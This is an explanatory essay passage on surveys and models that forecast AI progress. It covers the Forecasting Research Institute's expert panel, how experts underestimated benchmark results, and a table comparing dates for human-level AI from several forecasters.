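The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveys experts differently. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and will ask the same people new questions every month until 2028. The panel has about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. It also has 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

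AI Impacts reaches far more researchers than the panel does, and chooses them by a rule that anyone can check. But the panel can track how individuals' views change. Many of its questions also have answers within a year or two, so the institute can find out who forecasts well and what those people expect in the long run. Panelists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their reasoning in the first three rounds.

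The panel's experts expect large effects from AI, but later than the heads of AI companies do. The median expert thought that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the automobile. Economists, computer scientists and the other groups of experts gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

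Even a careful survey can be misreported. The institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked experts what percentage of panelists would end up saying that each best matched reality. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose the fastest, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any software engineer. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that rapid progress won't happen could still expect 23% of the panel to think it had. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

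The panel's forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too low. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a test of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve just five, and one reader noted that earlier models had already solved three between them. But the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests.

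Panelists disagreed widely about whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Live Science reported. That supports the higher forecasts, though a single event is weak evidence about who forecasts well.

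### How few dates rest on the survey

Sarma and colleagues collected forecasts made in several ways, including one by Samotsvety, a small team chosen for its members' forecasting records. With Crox's recalculation of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's work to include AI's contribution to AI research, the main dates are:

| Forecast | Central date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | 2047 | AI researchers' answers |
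| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 2043 | its members' judgment |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | biology and computing trends |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | the same, with newer data |
| Davidson's model, with 2025 data | 2030 | computing trends and AI's help with research |
| Direct Approach, March 2026 | 2033 | scaling laws and computing trends |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | 2033 | its users' predictions |

The forecasts are for different milestones, and the one on Metaculus is easier to reach than most, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Only AI Impacts' own forecast starts from the survey. Some of the other forecasters had surely seen it, and it may have affected their judgment, but removing it from the other models would not change their results.

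Cotra's model has had more influence on how people calculate dates. Davidson extended it, Epoch AI built a version that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with the predictions of forecasters in a tournament. The date she forecast in 2020 was about as late as the survey's, but her model had separate parts, so Crox could find and replace the faulty one. Nobody can do that with the survey's date of 2047, because the survey doesn't record each respondent's reasoning.

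Grace told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that forecasters shouldn't take researchers' dates as their main guess, though the answers might be useful in combination with other evidence. She thought more researchers would give early dates if HLMI were very close. Their answers could only serve as a useful warning if they were published quickly, and AI Impacts has been slow to publish its 2024 results.
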